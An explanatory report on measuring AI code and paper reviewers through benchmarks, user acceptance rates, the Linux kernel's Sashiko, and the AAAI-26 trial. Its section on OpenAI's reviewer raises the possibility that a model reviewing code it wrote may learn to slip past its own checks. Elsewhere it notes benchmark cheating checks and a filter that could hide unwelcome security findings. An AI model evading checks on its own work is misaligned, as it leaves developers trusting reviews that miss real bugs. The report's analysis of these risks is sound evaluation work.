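These figures are not comparable with the one third in *CR-Bench-v2*. Claude Opus 5 is a newer model than any in that test, and it could explore the project, whereas the systems built for *CR-Bench-v2* could not use tools or run code. All the *CR-Bench-v2* bugs surfaced after merging, and they come from only 11 projects. CRBugBench is stricter in one respect, because it counts only the first five findings.

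GPT-5-mini was run on both tests, so its scores give a rough idea of how much these differences matter. On CRBugBench, it caught 54.7% of the bugs found before merging but only 33.4% of those found afterwards. On *CR-Bench-v2*, it caught 23.4% in a single pass and 33.7% with revision. The tests may therefore be about equally hard for bugs found after merging, and much of the gap between the headline scores may come from the newer model and the easier half of the bugs. The similarity between these scores could also be a coincidence, since the set-ups differ so much.

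CRBugBench has the advantage that its judges have a simpler task, deciding whether a finding matches the known bug. Three AI judges vote on each match. In a check of 40 reviews, their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human ones (kappa 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

But the test does not penalise false alarms, so listing more findings cannot lower the score. These are the results for three generations of Claude Opus, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark.

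| Model | Findings per review | Bugs caught by the first finding | Bugs caught by the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

Claude Opus 5 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 24 points when the first five findings are counted, but by only 6 points when just the first is counted. Much of its advantage comes from the additional findings, and its reviews contain about three times as many words. The additional findings did identify real bugs, so the improvement is not just padding. But Claude Opus 5 makes about six claims per review, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many are true apart from the one that matches the known bug.

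Prompting can have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 for more comprehensive reviews, it wrote 4.7 findings on average instead of 2.8, and the catch rate within its first five findings rose from 58% to 64%.

Scores also depend on what counts as catching a bug. Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and reported a problem in that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug itself in 56.2%. A benchmark that gave credit for commenting on the right file would overstate the catch rate by 24 points.

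### Errors missing from the key

An answer key rarely lists every error in a piece of work. Suppose a change contains four real bugs, one of which is in the key, and a tool reports all four along with one false alarm. Its true precision is 80%, but a scorer who trusts the key will calculate 20%. This effect can be large. In *CR-Bench*, only 3% to 5% of comments hit the known bug, while the judge considered 48% to 84% useful.

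The usefulness rate in *CR-Bench-v2* reduces this problem but does not remove it. A comment that identifies a second, more serious bug counts as a valid suggestion, just as a remark about style would, so a tool that is better at finding unlisted bugs gets no special credit for it.

Bugs missing from the key distort a catch rate less. If the listed bugs are a fair sample of all the bugs, a tool's catch rate on them is a good estimate of its overall catch rate, even if the key is very incomplete. But a key based on what people noticed is probably skewed. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than AI agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while the agents were better at catching severe bugs and ones that make software unreliable. A key built only from human comments would favour tools that look for the same things as people.

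Human reviewers' comments also reflect their sympathies. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who gave each of 210 referees one of two versions of a medical paper. The versions differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Referees found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference, and they rated the methods higher in the version where it worked. An answer key made from their comments would have listed more errors for the no-difference version, although the methods were identical.

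A test called AACR-Bench makes its answer key more complete by adding errors that AI found and people confirmed. Yang and colleagues point out that such a key still cannot reveal bugs that AI models fail to find. Their own comparison of people and agents has the same limit, because it includes only bugs that somebody eventually found. They calculate that people caught half of these bugs, the best agent caught 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%. Including bugs that nobody has noticed would lower all three figures.

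### Unrepresentative errors

Researchers who plant errors know what those errors are, but they may not know of others in the same work, and the planted errors may differ from ordinary ones. CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. The BMJ papers had nine major errors each, and Schroter and colleagues concede that referees would not normally receive papers that bad.

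Natural bugs avoid this, but filtering them introduces another bias. *CR-Bench-v2* kept 584 of the 2,294 bugs in the SWE-Bench collection it draws on. An AI model decided which bugs a reviewer could have prevented. If it rejected some because it could not work out how to detect them, the remaining bugs are easier for AI reviewers to catch than the full set. The filters also removed bugs that arose from several changes made at different times, which may be among the hardest to catch.

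A filtered key can still contain mistakes. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of their bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the information available. If the same proportion holds for the whole benchmark, a perfect reviewer would score only about 92%. Because the sample is small, the true share of valid bugs could be anywhere from 80% to 97%.

### Leaked answers

Both benchmarks draw on public projects, so an AI model may recognise a bug because it trained on the corrected code or on the discussion of the bug. Tests of human reviewers can have a similar problem. Some of the BMJ's referees found the original articles while searching for related work, and either assumed that the papers must be good or realised that someone had tampered with them and looked harder.

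Yang and colleagues deleted all later history from each copy of a project, restricted internet access and checked the agents' activity for cheating, but found none. These precautions cannot remove what a model learned in training, so the researchers also built 800 more tasks from two private repositories at a large company, which the models could not have seen. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on these tasks.

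Leakage may explain some of this drop, but the private tasks were also harder. Only 22.8% of their bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and the private repositories were far larger. The difference in visibility accounted for about a fifth of the gap. Nobody has measured how much of the rest comes from memorised answers. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build a test from their company's own recent bugs. This avoids the question of memorisation and makes the test more like the tool's actual work.

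### Work with no agreed answer

Some kinds of work can't be given an ordinary answer key. Experts may disagree about whether a philosophical argument succeeds, and they can't settle it by running a program or looking at a later fix. A 2026 dataset of conceptual arguments uses ratings of the arguments instead. A critic scored against such ratings can do well by sharing the raters' mistakes, as it can with an ordinary preference score.

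Careful ratings can still be informative, as the editors' grades were for human referees. But a developer needs to know how often the raters agree before drawing strong conclusions from a score. If two experts give the same verdict only 60% of the time, a critic that matches one of them 60% of the time may be as good as the other expert, and a higher score may only mean that it has learned one person's tastes.

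Even in these fields, some errors are matters of fact. An essay may misquote a source, contradict itself or draw a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. A researcher can plant such errors and count how many a critic finds, then use expert ratings for the parts of the critique that can't be checked against a list of known errors.

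## What users accept and praise in deployed review tools

A test with known errors measures what a review tool can find. To learn whether people will act on those findings, developers look at how they respond to the tool in their ordinary work. Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's reviewer led authors to change their code after 52.7% of its comments, and that over 80% of reactions to it were positive. By then the tool was checking every pull request inside the company and more than 100,000 a day from outside. OpenAI has an interest in these figures because it also offers the reviewer to customers.

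In a talk about the same work, Trębacz gave a reason for relying on users instead of hired graders. OpenAI had paid very experienced software engineers to grade the reviewer's comments, but they found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct, because the code wasn't theirs and they would never have to maintain it.

### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI deliberately made its reviewer selective. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for comments that developers would trust. They describe the value of a comment as

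$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{wrong}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

The developer pays the checking cost whether or not the comment is right. A comment is worth making if the total is above zero, which happens when

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{checking}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Here are some invented examples, in minutes of a developer's time. A false alarm always wastes 20 minutes on top of the checking.

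| Comment | Saved if correct | Checking | Chance of being correct needed | Average gain at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug, easy to check | 240 | 10 | 12% | +100 |
| Serious bug, hard to check | 240 | 60 | 31% | +50 |
| Minor bug | 30 | 10 | 60% | −5 |
| Remark about style | 6 | 10 | Never worth making | −17 |

No single level of precision suits every review comment. A 50% chance of being correct is excellent for a comment about a serious bug but too low for one about a minor bug. A comment about style wastes time even if it is certainly true. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a code comment in a personal research notebook.

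By this arithmetic, a tool should report possible serious bugs even if seven out of eight reports are wrong, provided that developers keep reading its comments despite the false alarms.

### Why a noisy tool can fix fewer bugs

The formula values each comment separately, but developers judge the tool as a whole. If most of its comments waste their time, they start to skim or ignore all the comments, including the correct ones. Trębacz and colleagues argue that even defences that work technically often fail because they are too impractical to use.

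Suppose some code contains 100 bugs. A noisy tool catches 60 of them but makes 240 comments, and a selective tool catches 40 with 50 comments. If developers check every comment, they fix more bugs with the noisy tool. If they check 90% of the selective tool's comments and half of the noisy tool's, they fix 36 bugs with the selective tool and 30 with the noisy one. With the selective tool's rate held at 90%, the noisy tool loses its advantage once developers check fewer than 60% of its comments.

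Users' reactions are worth taking seriously because whether a caught bug gets fixed depends partly on the tool's precision and its users' goodwill. A catch rate measured in a laboratory doesn't capture either. A paid rater's preference is a weaker guide here, because the rater never has to decide whether to open the tool's next review.

Even when developers accept a tool's comments, the bugs it misses remain unfixed. Gemini Code Assist ranked third for usefulness in *CR-Bench-v2*, but acting on every one of its comments would have fixed only about 14 of the 174 known bugs.

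### Bugs that nobody reacts to

Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The other 64% got no comments, so they don't affect the acceptance rate, whether the code was correct or the reviewer missed a serious bug.

Suppose one tool makes 20 comments on code with 100 bugs, and 10 of those comments lead to fixes. Another makes 80 comments on the same code, and 40 lead to fixes. Both have a 50% acceptance rate, but developers fix four times as many bugs with the second. Users could be equally happy with either, since they don't know about the remaining bugs.

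OpenAI also tested its reviewer on known bugs, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. The bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test leaves out anything that both the earlier reviewer and the people overlooked. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test includes only issues humans have already identified and cannot show whether new findings are correct.

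The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. The reviewer caught a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex. Authors also changed the code after 53% of comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of comments on those by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

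They call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the reviewer in this way. Experiments have found that people follow AI advice when it is wrong, but a review without comments contains no advice to question. Praise could make this worse, since developers who trust the tool have more reason to stop looking for bugs themselves.

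One way to look for missed bugs is to count how many turn up later. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed fixes. This would be better evidence than positive reactions, but they give no figures, and the coding models and OpenAI's other checks may have improved over the same period.

### What developers told CodeRabbit

Researchers outside these companies have begun to study how users respond to review tools in public projects. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined CodeRabbit, the most widely installed code-review app on GitHub. They collected 31,073 of its comments, each with a developer's reply, from 239 projects. They sorted 297 by hand and used GPT-5.1 to sort the rest, after checking that it agreed reasonably well with their labels.

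Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The reasons for rejection are more informative than the total. The table shows Lin and colleagues' figures converted into shares of all comments that received a reply.

| Developer's response | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 36.4% |
| Discussed with colleagues | 7.3% |
| Rejected as a false alarm | 24.4% |
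| Rejected as already handled or outside the scope of the change | 8.3% |
| Rejected as valid but unwanted | 23.6% |

Developers rejected almost as many valid suggestions as false alarms. One valid suggestion from CodeRabbit was to handle the errors that a function might receive from a server. The developer replied that the project was a prototype and didn't need error handling yet. One of the false alarms was a warning that a program might load pages forever, but the server already prevented this.

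Similar acceptance rates can also hide differences in accuracy. Developers rejected 56.2% of comments about functionality and 56.7% of comments about maintainability, but they called 35.1% of the functionality comments invalid, compared with 25.1% of the maintainability comments.

Lin and colleagues studied only the CodeRabbit comments that received replies, so the 36.4% is not an acceptance rate for all of the tool's comments. CodeRabbit had made 332,693 comments in these projects, and over 90% got no answer. Some developers may have fixed the problem without replying, and others may never have read the comment. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 3%, if none of the unanswered comments were accepted, to about 94%, if all of them were.

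The complaint rate also depends on whether comments without replies are counted. Developers called 7,570 comments false alarms, which is 24% of the comments with replies but only 2.3% of all comments. Anthropic's figure of under 1% of findings marked incorrect may also be low partly because people seldom mark findings at all.

The share of CodeRabbit comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month over two years. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool became more useful, which is plausible, since the share of rejections due to invalid suggestions also fell. Developers may also have grown more willing to follow the tool's suggestions.

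Lin and colleagues suggest training a small model to predict which comments developers will reject, so that a tool can withhold them. Their best model identified 87% of the rejected comments, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. If developers would reject 563 of every 1,000 comments, as in the full data, the filter would block about 720, including 230 of the 437 that they would have accepted or discussed. It would also learn to block valid criticism that developers don't want to hear. That may be right for a remark about style, but not for a security hole the author would rather not fix.

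### Resolved comments

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues collected 54,791 comments by AI agents on 342 Python projects and counted how often someone marked the discussion as resolved. Nearly all the comments came from GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

Codex had a resolution rate of 54.8%, close to the 52.7% that OpenAI reported from inside the company. This mildly supports OpenAI's figure, although marking a discussion as resolved is different from changing the code.

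Copilot had the highest rate, but its comments covered different subjects. Cynthia and colleagues used an AI model to classify the comments. The last column below combines their results to show how many of every 100 comments concerned a functional defect (missing or incorrect behaviour) and were marked as resolved.

| Tool | Comments | Resolved | Resolved comments about functional defects, per 100 comments |
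|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 13 |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 59 |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 49 |

Copilot had the highest resolution rate but by far the fewest resolved comments about defects. Many of its resolved comments concerned documentation or other ways to write the same code. A developer who wants to prevent failures could therefore choose a different tool from one who looks only at the resolution rate. The table doesn't show that Copilot is the worst reviewer, though, because comments that aren't about defects can be useful and nobody checked whether the reported defects were real.

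Developers were also more likely to act on comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, acting on 75.5% of these compared with 64.6% of the others. Comments with replacement code may have been better, but the code also makes a comment easier to accept, even when it is wrong. The comments that developers acted on were slightly shorter than the rest, with a median of 356 characters compared with 405, so these users did not reward length as many paid raters do.

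Cynthia and colleagues call resolution an imperfect proxy for usefulness. They read 470 discussions that nobody had marked as resolved and found that the developer had accepted the advice or made the change in 114 of them. Developers can also mark a discussion as resolved without fixing anything.

Neither study tested whether the accepted suggestions were correct. Both count a suggestion as a success if a developer applies it, even if it is wrong or trivial. The researchers also couldn't be sure that the rejected suggestions were wrong. Trębacz spent an hour confirming one correct comment. A busier developer might have rejected it after five minutes, and Lin and colleagues would then have counted it as a false alarm.

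### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have seen an AI reviewer tested on known bugs and have argued publicly about noise. Programmers send proposed changes, called patches, to mailing lists, where others review them and maintainers decide what to accept. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, posted in March 2026, Gushchin (2026) announced an AI reviewer that would read all the patches sent to several of these lists. Sashiko was using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gushchin works for Google, which pays for the computing.

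Kernel developers who fix a bug often add a "Fixes:" tag that names the change that introduced it. Gushchin took an unfiltered set of 1,000 recent bugs with such tags and ran Sashiko on the changes that had introduced them. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, and Gushchin thought some were almost impossible to spot by reading the code. The score had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier, before the team improved the instructions and switched to better models.

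This is strong evidence that Sashiko can find bugs that people overlook, but it doesn't show how often the tool raises false alarms. After reading some of the reviews, Gushchin judged that the tool was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes picked on minor points. Measuring the false alarm rate properly would require a set of patches known to be free of bugs. When Gushchin asked for one, the maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes doubted that the kernel had any perfect patches.

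Stoakes (2026), who helps maintain the kernel's memory-management code, responded to the announcement of Sashiko by calling it noisy but useful, and planned to fix some bugs it had found. Within a week, Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management patches go forward, proposed holding patches back until their authors had resolved or convincingly refuted all of Sashiko's questions, and Stoakes objected. Only about half of Sashiko's output was right, Stoakes said, and the rest could be irrelevant or badly wrong and take a long time to decode. Sashiko could produce such comments indefinitely, while the people who had to answer them were already overworked.

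Gushchin answered that a system finding every bug with a 20% false-alarm rate would be attractive. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was very far from that. In an earlier message, Gushchin had said, without hard data, that the instructions Sashiko grew out of were written to avoid false alarms and missed real problems as a result.

Some of the disagreement was about whether to count hits per review or per comment. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, explains that the hit rate of about 60% that Morton cited was per review. Stoakes pointed out that the rate per comment must be lower. A review with several comments has several chances to include a correct one.

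The analysis covers 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews contained at least one correct finding, and each finding were right independently of the others, about 33% of findings would be correct. Real findings aren't independent, so this figure is rough, but it shows how Morton could consider the tool mostly helpful while Stoakes considered it mostly mistaken.

About 9% of the findings concerned bugs that were already in the kernel before the patch. They appeared in 19% of the reviews and on average took up over a quarter of the text in those reviews. An author might reasonably decline to fix someone else's bug, and an acceptance rate would count that correct finding as a failure. Such findings can still be valuable. In a June message, Stoakes quotes another developer, Kiryl Shutsemau, who was submitting fixes for six existing bugs that Sashiko had flagged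 while reviewing unrelated work.

*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) gives some figures on how kernel developers respond, based on a month of emails from Sashiko and from Syzbot, an older system that reports crashes found by automated testing.

| | Emails with a reply | Emails with a confirmed bug | Confirmed bugs as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sashiko | 21.2% | 9.3% | 44% |
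| Syzbot | 19.5% | 16.4% | 84% |

Developers answered the two systems about equally often, but confirmed nearly twice as many of Syzbot's reports. The 44% for Sashiko is close to Stoakes's estimate. But nearly four in five of Sashiko's emails got no reply, and an unanswered report isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers built a tool that writes programs to demonstrate the bugs Sashiko reports. In one case, the tool demonstrated a memory error only after the faulty patch had been merged into the main kernel.

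Opinions of Sashiko remained divided. In the thread *Stop false review statements*, one developer called much of its output useless noise, while another trusted it significantly more than human reviews. In the same thread in May, Tso (2026) wrote that the developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, had first sent Sashiko's reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer. After finding the false-alarm rate low enough, they asked for the reviews to be posted to their whole mailing list. In July, after a dispute about Sashiko, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* that Torvalds, the kernel's creator, had defended AI as a useful tool.

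In the ext4 trial, the developers had to decide whether the noise was tolerable in their own work, which a benchmark could not have decided for them. They could not learn from the trial how many bugs Sashiko missed, but they had a rough idea of that from Gushchin's test.

A false alarm can do more damage than wasting time. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one reader argued that a convincing false alarm could lead a developer to add a bug while trying to fix one that didn't exist. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, thought the worry was overblown and had never seen Sashiko wrongly insist on a fix. Another reader, calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, described a milder problem, in which Sashiko correctly identified a bug but suggested confusing solutions. If a developer made a harmful change because of a false alarm, an acceptance rate would count it as a success. To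 detect the harm, someone would have to track whether changes developers make in response to reviews later need fixes of their own.

### The AAAI-26 survey and test

Biswas and colleagues, who ran the AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, surveyed authors and programme committee members for their opinions and received 5,834 responses. They also tested the same system on published papers in which they had planted weaknesses. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

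Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews led by the most on identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points respondents had not considered (0.61). They were rated worse than human reviews for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

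These ratings do not show that the AI found more errors than people did. Among committee members, 49.4% said the AI had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Nearly as many (46.6%) said it had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

The comparison may also favour the AI. Respondents knew which reviews came from it, and its reviews contained no marks or recommendations. Authors tend to rate a review lower when it recommends rejecting their paper, so human reviewers could have received lower ratings because of their recommendations. This might help explain why the AI's lead was larger among authors than among committee members. The survey was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

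For the test, an AI model inserted 783 weaknesses into copies of papers from the previous year's conference, and another AI model judged whether each review identified the weakness inserted in its paper. The researchers compared the full system with a single request to an AI model.

| Type of weakness | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
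| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The system showed similar strengths and weaknesses in the survey and the test. Users praised it most for finding technical errors, and it caught 76.4% of planted correctness errors. Their most common written complaint was that it judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly, and it caught fewer than half of the planted weaknesses in significance. Users can therefore learn something accurate about what a tool does well, even without a list of the errors it should catch.

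The test cannot confirm that the AI deserved its higher ratings, because the survey compared the AI with people and the test compared it only with a simpler AI. The test also did not count false alarms, which survey respondents thought were more common in the AI reviews.

The test revealed that the system found some weaknesses in significance but left them out of the final review, a problem that readers of the reviews could not have seen. The stage that looked specifically for these weaknesses caught 53.3% of them, but the final review included only 44.8%.
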